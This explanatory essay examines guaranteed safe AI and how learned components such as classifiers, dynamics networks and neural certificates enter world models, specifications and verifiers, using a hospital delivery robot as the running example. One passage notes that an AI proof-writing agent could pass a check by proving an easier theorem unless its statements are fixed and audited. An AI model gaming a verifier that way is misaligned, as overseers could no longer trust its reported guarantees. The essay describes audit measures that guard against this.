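# Learned components inside formal safety models: does unexamined judgment return?

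## How a formal safety guarantee is built and where learned parts enter

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system obeys a stated rule inside a mathematical description of its surroundings. Engineers already use such proofs for some safety-critical parts of aircraft and railways. A group of AI researchers wants to extend the method to AI systems that act with considerable independence, an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". The standard statement of the idea is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen others, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

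The motive for a formal guarantee is dissatisfaction with testing. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a thesis he wrote as a programme director at the British research funder ARIA, argued that an evaluation that finds no problems gives very little confidence about prompts outside its test set. He wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Nora Ammann drew a comparison with civil engineering in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She said that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s apparently fell down within ten years, while today's engineers can state how unlikely a particular bridge is to fail under a particular load.

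Bridge engineers, however, mostly know what their symbols refer to. In a guarantee about an AI system, some of the mathematics may be learned in training. For example, one neural network may determine what counts as a person, another may predict where people will walk, and a language model may draft the rule. Whether a proof with such parts is still valuable depends on what it establishes.

### World model, specification, verifier

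The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification formally defines, in terms of the world model, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that the world model is best thought of as separate from any internal picture of the world an AI system may have. Developers write the specification in terms of the world model, and the verifier relies on the same model, so neither accounts for anything the model leaves out.

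The example used throughout is an invented hospital robot that carries medicines along corridors under one rule: always, if a person is within two metres, speed is at most 0.5 metres per second. Dalrymple listed control systems for robots in human environments among the applications he was considering. A world model for this robot needs a set of possible states, each recording the robot's position and speed and the position of everyone nearby. It also needs dynamics, which describe how hard the robot can brake, how fast people walk, and whether they can step out of doorways.

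In the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, a defender of the framework argued that a world model has to predict only the variables that matter to the specification. For example, one can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. A sceptic replied that those few variables may depend on arbitrary other things, so predicting them could be as hard as predicting the world. This objection is strong for an AI system that talks to people and weaker for a robot in a hospital corridor, though people there can also act unpredictably, such as by running, fainting or pushing beds around blind corners.

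### From a sentence to a formula

To prove anything about the robot's rule, someone has to translate it into logic. The basic parts are predicates, statements that are either true or false in any given state. The rule needs two predicates, *near* for "a person is within two metres" and *slow* for "speed is at most 0.5 m/s".

The labelling function L takes a state x and returns the set of predicates true in x. Inside the world model, checking the predicate *near* takes only simple geometry, because the state already contains everyone's position as numbers. L computes the distance from the robot to each person and includes *near* in the set if the smallest distance is two metres or less.

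On the ward, the robot has a camera image instead of those numbers, so it needs another labelling function to determine the same predicate from the image. The two functions share a name, but one is defined on states and the other on observations, so showing that they agree requires an argument.

Predicates describe single moments, while a safety rule covers a stretch of time. Temporal logic bridges the gap with operators that apply to a whole trajectory, meaning a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Two of them are enough here:

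- "Always p", usually written G p, is true of a trajectory if p holds in every one of its states.
- "Eventually p", written F p, is true if p holds in at least one of them.

Each operator can define the other, since "eventually p" is the same as "it is not the case that always not-p". The robot's rule becomes

φ = G (*near* → *slow*)

where the arrow means "if … then". A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies φ perfectly. That is why developers usually add a task requirement such as F *delivered*, "eventually the medicine reaches the ward". Ammann, in her essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, described this pairing as a reach-avoid problem: reach the goal states while staying out of the forbidden ones. "Always" need not mean for all eternity, either. She quoted the original paper's suggestion of deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must pass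 verification again or shut down.

Real specifications can be much richer. Dalrymple's sample specification sets an upper bound on the probability that someone is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI controller had done nothing. Expressing this requires probabilities and counterfactuals as well as temporal operators. But it still depends on a predicate, *Injured*, and someone or something has to decide when that predicate applies.

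### What the proof establishes

The verifier's conclusion always has the form "in model M, system S satisfies specification φ." As a claim about the world, it is conditional on M describing the world accurately enough.

Suppose the robot cruises at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then brakes at 1 m/s² for half a second to reach 0.5 m/s. In those 0.7 seconds it travels 0.575 metres, 0.2 while reacting and 0.375 while braking. If M caps human walking speed at 1.5 m/s, someone walking straight at the robot covers at most 1.05 metres in the same time, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 1.625 metres. A robot that reacts as soon as anyone comes within 3.625 metres will therefore have slowed to 0.5 m/s before *near* becomes true, and if it stays slow until the person has gone, φ holds. This proof is complete provided M also rules out people appearing from doorways closer than 3.625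 metres. If M allows that, the controller must keep the robot slow whenever it passes a door.

If a nurse runs towards the robot at 3 m/s, she crosses the two-metre line while the robot is still moving at about 0.8 m/s. The proof has no mistake, but the hospital's rule fails because M included no running nurses.

Let B be the set of all trajectories that M allows when S is in control. The verifier shows that every trajectory in B satisfies φ. If everything that can happen in the hospital corresponds to some trajectory in B, then everything that can happen there satisfies φ. The verifier provides no evidence for this correspondence. A model for which it holds is a sound over-approximation, meaning that the model allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more.

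Correspondence also requires the symbol *near* to pick out the situations in the corridor that the hospital means by "a person is within two metres". Philosophers and computer scientists call this link between a symbol and what it stands for grounding. A proof uses *near* according to its formal definition and would be equally valid if the symbol were called *q*.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann answered the worry that no model is ever perfect by appealing to over-approximation: a model must be accurate but need not be exact, so it can leave a variable's value open as long as the stated bound on it is true. The robot's designers could set the bound on human speed at 4 m/s instead of 1.5. The proof would then cover the running nurse, but the robot would start braking much earlier. Ammann also wanted a runtime monitor that compares incoming data with the model's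 predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they diverge. This seems the right way to handle walking speed. It is less obvious how to be conservative about what a person looks like, because a concept has no numerical bound to loosen.

Many guarantees are probabilistic. Dalrymple gave the typical form: if the system meets condition A at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a certain range. Where the modeller cannot assign probabilities, the model can leave them unspecified, and the verifier must then establish the bound for the worst case. That bound might be one in a million, and it is also a probability in the model M.

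Dalrymple and colleagues graded verification methods by strength on a numbered scale, and in his thesis Dalrymple counts methods at level 7 and above as guaranteed safe. Level 9 requires sound upper bounds on the probability of a violation, with a proof certificate that a simple program can check. Level 8 relies on estimates with practical bounds on how quickly they converge to the right answer. At level 7, an AI system reasons coherently about the world model while an adversarial search looks for the worst case, which assures correctness only in the limit of unlimited computation. "Guaranteed" therefore covers some methods that a mathematician would hesitate to call proof, even when the model and the specification are not in question.

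### Three places for learning to enter

The robot's controller may well be a neural network. The framework is designed to handle this case, since the controller is S, the system being examined, and the verifier is meant to detect whether it drives too fast near people. Neural certificates, which are networks trained to supply part of a proof, can also be checked. Learning causes a different problem when it supplies M or φ, which the verifier uses to judge S.

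In the hospital, this can happen in three places. One is the camera classifier behind *near*, which engineers train on images labelled by people and which serves as the labelling function on observations. If it misses a patient lying on the floor, the robot's software evaluates *near* as false, and the robot passes the patient at full speed while still following its formal rule.

Another is the part of the world model that deals with people. The cap of 1.5 m/s was a crude assumption, and it makes the robot slow because the model has to treat every visitor as about to walk straight into the robot. A network trained on recorded movements could predict that most people walking along a wall will keep following it, which would let the robot go faster. The proof would then hold only for people who move as the network predicts.

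The last place a learned part can enter is the rule itself. Suppose the hospital asks a language model to read its incident reports and the relevant safety standards and propose a specification. Suppose it proposes G (*near* → *slow*), with two metres and 0.5 m/s as the thresholds. The verifier can establish that the robot obeys this formula, but not whether two metres is enough for a patient on crutches or whether the specification should have included a second clause about people in wheelchairs.

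The formalism allows all of this. Dalrymple pointed out that neural networks are, semantically, continuous functions, so a language for world models can express them easily, though their size is a practical obstacle. He wanted AI involved in modelling because, he argued, humans cannot hard-code the categories into which a world model divides the world. He cited Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods of learning outperform hand-built knowledge. He expected AI "copilots" to develop models and specifications with human experts, extracting physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, taking equations from scientific papers, and in some cases conjecturing models from data alone. Human teams would then audit the result, because the whole certification depends on it.

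Robotics is independently moving in the same direction. The University of York noted in 2026 that learned world models have greatly improved prediction and planning, and that safety-critical uses have additional requirements, including explicit assumptions, defined operating boundaries and evidence for assurance.

### How much learning the framework allows

Dalrymple and colleagues graded world models from level 0 to level 5, roughly in order of the safety each would offer. Level 0 has no explicit world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the AI system and its training. Level 5 also uses no particular world model, but it requires a specification that holds in all possible worlds. Level 4 requires a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law. It is hard to imagine such a model of hospital visitors.

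Most models anyone could build for the robot fall on levels 1 to 3. A level 1 model is a black-box simulator trained on data. For the hospital, it would be a network that predicts people's next positions from their current ones, and an engineer could not find a readable rule in it such as "people walk at most this fast".

At level 2, the learned system generates readable probabilistic causal models, which specify what influences what and with what probability. Developers can test such a generator by checking whether it assigns enough credence to models that human scientists have already proposed. A level 3 model is also a causal model, and machine learning may have helped to write it, but human domain experts have audited all of it.

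At higher levels, the proof depends less directly on the network. At level 1 the network is the model, but by level 3 it has only drafted the model, and an expert can accept or reject the text without any view about the network. Dalrymple set his programme to work on levels 2 to 4, which excludes the black box. The defender in the online discussion was more permissive, and suggested training a black-box model to predict every variable that the definition of harm needs. The defender said it would be easy to tell whether such a model predicts harm, but conceded that it would not be interpretable and so "you may not trust it very much", except perhaps with some guarantee from learning theory. This concedes much of the point made by the sceptic, who had asked why a world model trained that way and never made interpretable should provide any safety guarantee at all.

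Even at level 3, a fully transparent model still has free parameters, as Dalrymple observed in a footnote about models of crime and social outcomes, and both the parameters and the overall structure can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. For example, an auditor can read "maximum walking speed: 1.5 m/s" without realizing that the data came from a ward for the elderly.

Specifications have a longer scale, from 0 to 7, and the middle of it matters most here. At level 4, the top of the specification is logic, and the concepts it uses come from uninterpreted neural networks. The robot's rule would look the same as above, G (*near* → *slow*), and anyone could read the "always", the "if … then" and the speed limit in it. But the camera classifier would determine when *near* is true. "Uninterpreted" means that nobody has explained what the network computes. A hospital manager could read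 the specification, agree with every word, and still not know what *near* covers.

At level 5, AI systems write the components of the specification and humans audit them. Instead of using a network, the specification might define *near* as a distance of at most two metres from the robot's outer shell to the closest point of any human body. This is an improvement because people can argue with the definition. For example, they can question whether it should count a hand stretched out from a bed, which it does. But the definition uses the term "human body", and the robot has to find human bodies in camera images while it is running. For a robot that has to see, moving from level 4 to level 5 removes the network from the specification but leaves it in the robot's perception, where the proof depends on an assumption about it.

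The world model, specification and verifier are also graded separately. A developer could combine a level 9, machine-checked proof with a level 4 specification and a level 1 world model. The certificate would be as rigorous as any, but it would only prove a relation between three mathematical objects, two of which contain networks that nobody has interpreted.

### Tacit judgment

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi provided an older vocabulary for describing how people apply a concept without being able to say how they do it. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) opens with the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a face they know among a thousand, for example, but usually cannot say how. The earlier example in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) was riding a bicycle, which someone can know how to do without being able to explain how they keep their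 balance.

Polanyi explained his examples by arguing that people can describe what they attend to directly, but are uncertain or ignorant about what they rely on while attending to something else. He said they know these things "subsidiarily". A person who recognises a face relies on its features in this way, and staring at a single feature destroys the meaning it had as part of the whole. Polanyi thought that explicit rules could help a skilled practitioner but could not replace the practical knowledge needed to apply them.

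A tacit judgment, as used here, is a decision about how a concept applies that someone makes without stating it as a rule others can inspect. Training the robot's classifier involves thousands of them. An annotator who draws a box around each person in a corridor image has to decide whether to box a patient completely covered by a blanket, a visitor behind a glass door, a reflection in a window, or the training dummy in the resuscitation room. Written instructions settle some of these cases, and the annotator settles the rest by eye. Training then fits the network to the pattern of those choices, so the classifier's behaviour depends on judgments that people made but did not state. Saying that the network's weights contain tacit knowledge would be a further step, because Polanyi was writing about human knowers, and the argument here does not require it.

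In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann, who supports the framework, granted that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. She argued that the advantage of guaranteed safe AI is that it makes its assumptions explicit and aims for models that are "human auditable, rather than black boxes". She made a similar argument for explicit specifications, saying that many different people can read them, object to them and hold somebody to account. She contrasted them with Constitutional AI, which trains a language model on a list of written principles, because it is not entirely clear how those principles translate into behaviour.

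The framework's central merit is that it makes assumptions explicit, but it is an open question how much of that merit remains when an assumption is a network's weights. The speed limit in the robot's rule is plainly explicit. For *near*, at specification level 4, the assumption is a file of network weights. The file is explicit in one sense, because anyone with access can copy it, put it under version control and print every number, though how much that counts for is disputed. A reader still can't tell from the numbers whether the network would count the patient under the blanket as a person.

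## Learned parts that are checked and learned parts that are trusted

Some networks can be checked without a person reading their weights, because a verifier can test the mathematical property that matters. The clearest example is a neural certificate, a network trained to supply part of a proof.

### Propose, check, retrain

Suppose the hospital robot is meant to drive along the middle of a corridor, and x is its distance from the centre line, positive to the left and negative to the right. The controller steers so that x′ = −x, where x′ is the rate at which x changes. The further the robot has drifted, the faster it comes back. Proving that it always returns is easy here because the equation has a simple solution, but most realistic systems have none. Engineers then look for a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number that behaves like energy. For a system x′ = f(x) with its target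 at 0 and a region D around the target, the function V must satisfy three conditions:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in D
- V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 at every other state in D

Here ∇V is the slope of V, and V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. For the robot, we can use V = x². Its slope is 2x and f is −x, so V̇ = −2x², which is negative whenever x is not zero. V therefore keeps falling, and the drift shrinks towards zero from any starting point.

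x² was easy to guess, but there is no general recipe for nonlinear systems. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) trained a network to serve as V by alternating between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the network until the conditions hold at a finite sample of states. The verifier then searches all of D for a state, other than the target, where V̇ ≥ 0 or V ≤ 0. The verifier is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas about numbers has a solution, so a report that no such state exists amounts to a proof. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it and some random points nearby to the sample and trains again.

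To follow the loop by hand, let D run from −2 to 2 and let the sample be 0.5 and 1. The learner might propose V = x² − x⁴/4, for which V̇ = −2x² + x⁴. That is about −0.44 at 0.5 and −1 at 1, so the candidate passes at both. The solver returns x = 1.5, where V̇ is about +0.56. Adding 1.5 to the sample rules out this candidate, and the learner might next propose V = x², for which V̇ = −2x². No nonzero x satisfies −2x² ≥ 0 or x² ≤ 0, so the solver finds no counterexample.

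Abate and colleagues demonstrated the method on the two-variable system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y, with a circle of radius 100 as D. The solver refuted the first two candidates and proved the third. The researchers could not guarantee that the loop ends for every system, but if it never ends, the engineers have no certificate, which is much better than having a false one.

Once the check passes, it no longer matters where V came from. The inequalities hold even if the sample was lopsided or the training code had a bug. V is a checked component because a verifier tests the property the proof needs from it and catches any error that would invalidate the proof. An auditor who distrusts neural networks can ignore the training and rerun the solver.

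### A certificate for the robot's rule

Lyapunov functions show that a system settles down. To show that it stays out of trouble, engineers use a barrier function B, which is at least zero wherever the system may start, negative in every unsafe state, and unable to drop below zero as the system moves. The robot's rule, speed at most 0.5 m/s whenever a person is within two metres, has a barrier function short enough to check on paper. Let d be the gap to the person in metres, v the robot's speed, and w the speed at which the person approaches. While the robot brakes from a higher speed to 0.5 m/s, take

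B = (d − 2) − (v² − 0.25)/2 − 1.5(v − 0.5)

The first term is the room left before the two-metre line. The second is the distance the robot still covers while braking at 1 m/s², and the third is the distance a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers in that time. In an unsafe state d is at most 2 and v is above 0.5, so B is negative, as it should be. During braking d falls at the rate v + w and v falls at the rate 1, which gives

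Ḃ = −(v + w) + v + 1.5 = 1.5 − w

The world model caps w at 1.5, so B never falls, and a robot that starts braking with B ≥ 0 never breaks the rule. (Its reaction time adds another half metre to the distance it needs.)

The algebra would be the same if a network had produced B. But the figure of 1.5 came from the world model, and no solver working inside that model can find the running nurse, for whom Ḃ is −1.5. The research literature also checks the barrier function while taking the model as given. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) start from given dynamics and a given safe set, and set out to verify only that a candidate network is a valid barrier function.

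### How large a system the check can handle

The computation needed for checking grows quickly with the number of state variables. Li, Zhong and colleagues (*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, 2025) needed about 21 hours to verify a controller for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables. For a drone with six, they could prove that it never leaves a certain set of states but not that it settles. For a drone with twelve, they had no proof. More than a million simulated flights of that drone all converged, but a longer search found states that violated the certificate's conditions, so the certificate was invalid.

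*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) has since moved the limit by certifying a ten-variable model of an epidemic spreading through a network. Training and checking together took 77 seconds. An earlier tool, FOSSIL, hit a one-hour time limit on models of the same kind with eight or more variables. Hyperlyve took 53 minutes on a two-jointed robot arm with four state variables, steered by a neural network. It cuts the region into pieces on which the neural network being checked is linear, so the slope of V is constant on each piece and the remaining inequality is much simpler. Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking networks of this type is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every case unless P = NP.

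Ten variables is not many for the hospital. Position and velocity in the plane take four numbers for the robot and four for each person, so a robot with two visitors already needs twelve. To handle larger systems, some researchers drop the solver. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes work that instead reuses the training samples to compute a statistical guarantee. This check is weaker because a certificate that passes it still has some probability of being wrong.

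Solver checks can also be loose. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) reran five earlier tools, which together certified 19 of 51 systems under their own conditions. Only 11 of those 19 certificates passed under the exact conditions. The original checks had made allowances, such as skipping a neighbourhood of the target or accepting answers correct only up to a tolerance. The strict check was inconclusive for four of the other eight, so those certificates may still be valid. Anyone relying on a "verified" certificate should still ask which inequalities the solver tested, and where.

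### Certificates for systems with chance in them

People in a corridor do not move by a fixed equation. A supermartingale certificate can allow for this because it is a function C that has to fall only on average at each step, and may rise on some steps. Suppose that from some state, C halves with probability 0.9 and triples with probability 0.1. Its expected next value is 0.9 × 0.5C + 0.1 × 3C = 0.75C, so C falls on average from that state.

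To bound the probability of an accident, engineers require C to be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 at the start, and at least a large number K in every unsafe state. A non-negative quantity that falls on average has at most a 1/K chance of climbing from 1 to K, so if K is a million, the system stays safe with probability at least 99.9999%. If C also falls by at least a fixed amount on average until the system reaches its goal, the same certificate shows that the system gets there with at least that probability.

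The check runs as before, with an average in place of a derivative. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes a procedure in which a verifier divides the state space into cells and proves the conditions for every state in each cell. High probabilities make this hard, because C has to climb from 1 to a million over a short distance and the bounds within a cell become loose. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) had the network represent the logarithm of C, which climbs only from 0 to about 14. They could then consistently verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

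Training may produce such certificates as a by-product. A reinforcement learning system often learns a value function, an estimate of the future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy satisfies its specification with probability one, its value function can be turned into a valid certificate, given a suitable reward and some conditions on how fast the system reaches its goal. The experiments used a small grid world. In practice a learned value function is only an approximation, so a certificate built from it would still have to pass the check.

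### Proofs written by AI

Machine-checked proofs follow the same pattern, with a language model proposing and a proof assistant checking. In Cao and colleagues' system, a language model proposes a certificate as a formula, and the software turns the required conditions into separate statements to prove. SMT solvers handle most of them. The rest go to an AI agent that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose small core program checks every step.

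One example has a starting region around the origin and an unsafe disc further out. The language model proposed a controller and the barrier function 1 − x₁² − x₂². Solvers proved three of the four conditions within seconds but timed out on the last, which involved a cosine. The Lean agent failed twice, first because of a wrong lemma name and then because of a mismatched argument. On its third attempt, it proved that the barrier function rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the boundary. The full method verified 81 of 105 benchmark systems, compared with 63 when the model had a single try without feedback.

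The agent may write only the body of the proof. The definitions, hypotheses and theorem statement are fixed beforehand, and an audit rejects placeholders and extra axioms. Otherwise the agent could pass by proving something easier. Nora Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's programme thesis builds on this division of labour, in which AI does the search while "the checker stays small and trusted". Ammann adds that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions.

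### What the checker needs

All of these checks work because the verifier has a formal condition to test. In "V decreases along the dynamics", V is a formula (a very long one if it is a network), the dynamics are a formula, and "decreases" is an inequality. The corresponding condition for the robot's camera classifier N would be that, for every image x the camera can take on the ward, N(x) = 1 if and only if a person is within two metres. N is as formal as V, but whether a person is within two metres is a fact about the ward, and the engineers use N because nobody has a formula for that fact in terms of pixels.

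A faster solver would not help, because the statement to be proved is missing. The classifier is therefore a trusted component, meaning that its correctness is an assumption of the proof and any error in it passes into the guarantee. The term "trusted" implies nothing about the classifier's quality, and evidence of that quality has to come from outside the proof. The same holds for predicates that compare an image with a phrase by numerical similarity.

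Engineers can try to bring the right-hand side into the model by building a simulator that renders images of the ward. The simulator records everyone's exact position in each scene, so "if someone is within two metres in the scene, N fires on its image" becomes a formal condition that a verifier could in principle prove. This is worth doing where the simulator is good, but the guarantee then depends on its builders' decisions, such as what a patient under a blanket looks like.

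Learned dynamics are also trusted. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues, notes that the dynamics f in a stability check may be a neural network. The verifier combines f, the controller and V into one function and bounds it the same way whether f came from physics or from training. The certificate is valid for f, and extending it to real people requires data to bound the model's error.

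### Robust around an image

An intermediate case is a check that verifiers can run on the classifier itself. α,β-CROWN, the tool in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, proves that a function F is positive for every input in a box. It computes a simple lower bound on F that holds across the box. If the bound is positive everywhere, the proof is done. Otherwise, the tool splits the box into smaller ones, where the bound is tighter, and repeats.

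To apply this to the robot's camera, let F be the classifier's score for "person" minus its score for "no person", and let the box contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel. A toy classifier with two pixels a and b might have F = 3a − 2b − 0.5. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, F is 0.7. If each pixel can shift by up to 0.1, the worst case is a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, where F is 0.2. This is positive, which proves the answer "person" for the whole box. With shifts of up to 0.15, F falls to −0.05 in the worst case, so the proof fails.

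Such a proof establishes that neither sensor noise within ε nor an attacker limited to changes of that size can flip the classifier's answer. It also extends a human judgment to more images than testing could cover. If an annotator labelled the photograph correctly, and ε is too small to change who is in the picture, then the classifier is right on every image in the box, including those nobody has looked at.

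A robustness proof checks that the network's label stays the same throughout the box, but the label's correctness is still taken on trust. A network that outputs "no person" for every image is perfectly robust at any ε. If the robot's classifier misses the patient under the blanket, a verifier may well be able to prove that it also misses the patient in every slightly noisier version of the photograph. The boxes are also small compared with ordinary change on a ward. When the patient turns over or the robot rolls forward ten centimetres, many pixels are likely to change by more than ε, which puts the next frame outside the box.

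The table sorts the robot's possible learned parts by the property the guarantee needs from each.

| Learned part | Status | What a verifier can test | What the guarantee takes as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Checked | It obeys the specification at every state the world model allows | The world model and the specification |
| Certificate (V, B or C) | Checked | The inequalities hold throughout the region | The dynamics, the region and the set of unsafe states |
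| Proof written by AI | Checked | Every step follows, and the theorem statement is unchanged | That the theorem is the one people wanted |
| Predicate (the classifier behind *near*) | Trusted | Its answer is stable around given images | That it fires when a person is near |
| Dynamics (a network predicting movement) | Trusted | Internal properties, such as a cap on predicted speed | That people move as it predicts |
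| Parameters (the 1.5 m/s cap) | Trusted | Whether the proof still works with a different value | That the value is true of this ward |
| Specification text | Trusted | It is well formed and does not contradict itself | That obeying it keeps people safe |

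## Learned classifiers as the terms of a safety specification

In the hospital's rule, G (*near* → *slow*), *near* means whatever the camera classifier labels as near, so a classifier error changes the rule the robot actually follows.

### From camera image to truth value

A classifier becomes a predicate when software applies a threshold to its score. For example, a network might take a camera image and output a score of 0.83 for "a person is within two metres". If the threshold is 0.5, the software sets *near* to true. The formula then uses only that truth value, so a score of 0.51 slows the robot as much as 0.99 would, and a score of 0.49 imposes no speed limit.

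Engineers make several choices that don't appear in the formula. They choose who labels the training images and what instructions the labelers get. If the method compares the camera image with reference examples, they also choose the examples and how to measure the distance between images. Finally, they choose the threshold. If a patient under a blanket scores 0.4, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 extends the rule's protection to that patient without changing the rule's text, but it probably also means slowing down for more laundry trolleys.

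The idea is not new. For neural networks as predicates, Dalrymple and colleagues cited a 2019 system by Jiayuan Mao and colleagues, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answered questions about pictures of simple objects, such as how many red cubes they contain. The network computed one vector for each object and another for the word "red", and an object counted as red if the two were similar enough. Mao and colleagues trained it on questions and answers instead of labelled objects, so nobody had told it which objects were red. (Training of this kind can, in principle, leave two concepts swapped.)

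Some newer methods handle the threshold differently. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) keeps the score as a "soft" truth value, such as 0.9 for "the robot will hit the obstacle", and reasons with these degrees of truth. This postpones the choice of a threshold, since the robot must eventually either brake or not. *Video2STL* (2026) fits thresholds to data. For a condition of the form "this quantity is at most δ", it takes δ from a high quantile of the values seen in successful runs. If the hospital fitted *slow* this way, and staff had marked every run that delivered the medicine as a success, the speed limit would reflect how fast robots drove in those runs. That limit might be safe, but the fitting procedure does not check whether it is.

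### Distance to a reference picture

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, start from a practical complaint: every new term in a robot's specification tends to need its own detector. A rule about a gripper holding an object needs a detector for holding, and a rule about dropping it may need another. Their logic, ETL for short, uses a single pretrained network that converts any image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes usually get similar lists. To define a term, an engineer supplies one or more reference images. If z is the embedding of the current image, the predicate is typically true when

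min d(z, g) ≤ ε

where g runs over the embeddings of the reference images, d is a distance and ε is the threshold. The temporal operators then work as they do in ordinary temporal logic.

In the worked example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the formula requires this to hold always. Over four frames, the distance to the nearest reference is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. Subtracting each distance from the threshold gives margins of 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The value of an "always" formula is its smallest margin, here −0.018, so the monitor correctly reports a violation at the fourth frame, when the robot grasps the object. With a threshold of 0.400, it would have reported the violation a frame early, and with 0.430 it would have missed it.

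ETL monitors a robot while it runs, so it raises an alarm once the robot breaks a rule but does not prove beforehand that the robot will follow it. ETL still shows clearly what a learned predicate consists of.

Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold in two ways, both of which need calibration runs with every frame correctly labelled. The first maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the predicate's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it identifies). Suppose five frames lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 from the reference, and the concept holds in the first, second and fourth. At a threshold of 0.2, the predicate identifies two of the three true cases with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.8. At 0.4, it identifies all three with one false alarm, for an F1 of about 0.86, the highest possible in this example.

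The other way to set the threshold is meant for cases where a miss is worse than a false alarm. For each calibration run, the engineer records the distance from the reference to the farthest true frame, then sorts these distances. With 40 runs and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the threshold is the 37th smallest distance. A theorem of conformal prediction then gives at least a 90% chance of catching every true frame in a new run of the same kind.

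The first test was a simulated car that had to reach some corners of a square and avoid another. The F1 scores for single predicates were 0.80 to 0.85. For one goal corner, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the corner to avoid, which is closer to a safety rule, the threshold made little difference. Recall went from 0.94 to 0.92, and about three alarms in ten were false with or without it. Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor was correct in more than 96% of frames. However, the published figures imply that the car was at the goal corner in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that always output "no" would have been correct about 95% of the time.

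Results on robot arms varied more. In simulation, ETL scored 0.897 on stacking blocks but 0.593 on sorting them into boxes by colour, where the two rival methods scored slightly lower. On recordings of real robots, its mean F1 was 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024 that is now a weak baseline. On the one task with four phases, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.585 and ETL 0.531.

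A further test on real recordings is more troubling. The predicate for "the gripper has released the object" had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.162, and its agreement with the truth was 0.163. Because it missed no releases, any "no" it returned would have been correct and would have raised agreement above precision. The two are almost equal, so it must have returned "yes" on practically every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go, and add that the monitor still got the order of grasping and releasing right in every episode. But a predicate that nearly always returns "yes" for release will pass that test whenever the robot holds something before the recording ends.

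They acknowledge that their predicates are "not yet fully interpretable in human-understandable terms", and that performance depends on whether the network happens to separate the relevant concepts. In the hospital example, an auditor could look at the reference photographs for *near*, which are more informative than a file of weights, but could not see which pictures the network treats as similar. The network may well place two pictures of the same corridor, with and without a patient on the floor, closer together than two pictures of that patient in different corridors.

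Obtaining correct labels is another difficulty. In the car simulation, being at a corner meant being within 0.25 units of a point, so the researchers could compute the correct labels with a formula and score the predicate against them. An engineer who has such a formula and the coordinates it requires has little need for the embedding. When the embedding is needed, someone usually has to label the frames, as Kapoor and colleagues did by hand for the real recordings that they could not label using the gripper's own sensor.

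### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models take images and text together, so an engineer can write the predicate as a question, such as "Is a person within two metres of the robot?" *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) uses such models to turn a picture into a list of objects and the relations between them. The predicate above is a relation, between a person and the robot. The models were highly reliable at listing objects, but identifying relations was substantially harder, and mistakes about the objects carried over into the relations.

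*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) tested open models small enough to run on a robot, using 100 images. The best, Gemma 3 27B, got 91.0% of "safe" predicates and 85.0% of "unsafe" ones right, while the 12B version got 83.3% and 67.0%. The larger model took 4.1 seconds per answer on average. At its cruising speed of 1 m/s, the hospital robot travels 4.1 metres in that time, which is more than the 3.625 metres at which the earlier proof requires it to react. Faster hardware may solve this, but for now the model would be more useful for deciding which rules apply on a ward than for evaluating *near*.

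Some systems let the model invent the predicates as well. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), the invented predicates therefore had no answer key, and the researchers had to compare the truth values with the images by hand. For one robot arm, four of the six predicates were right every time and the other two were right 60% of the time.

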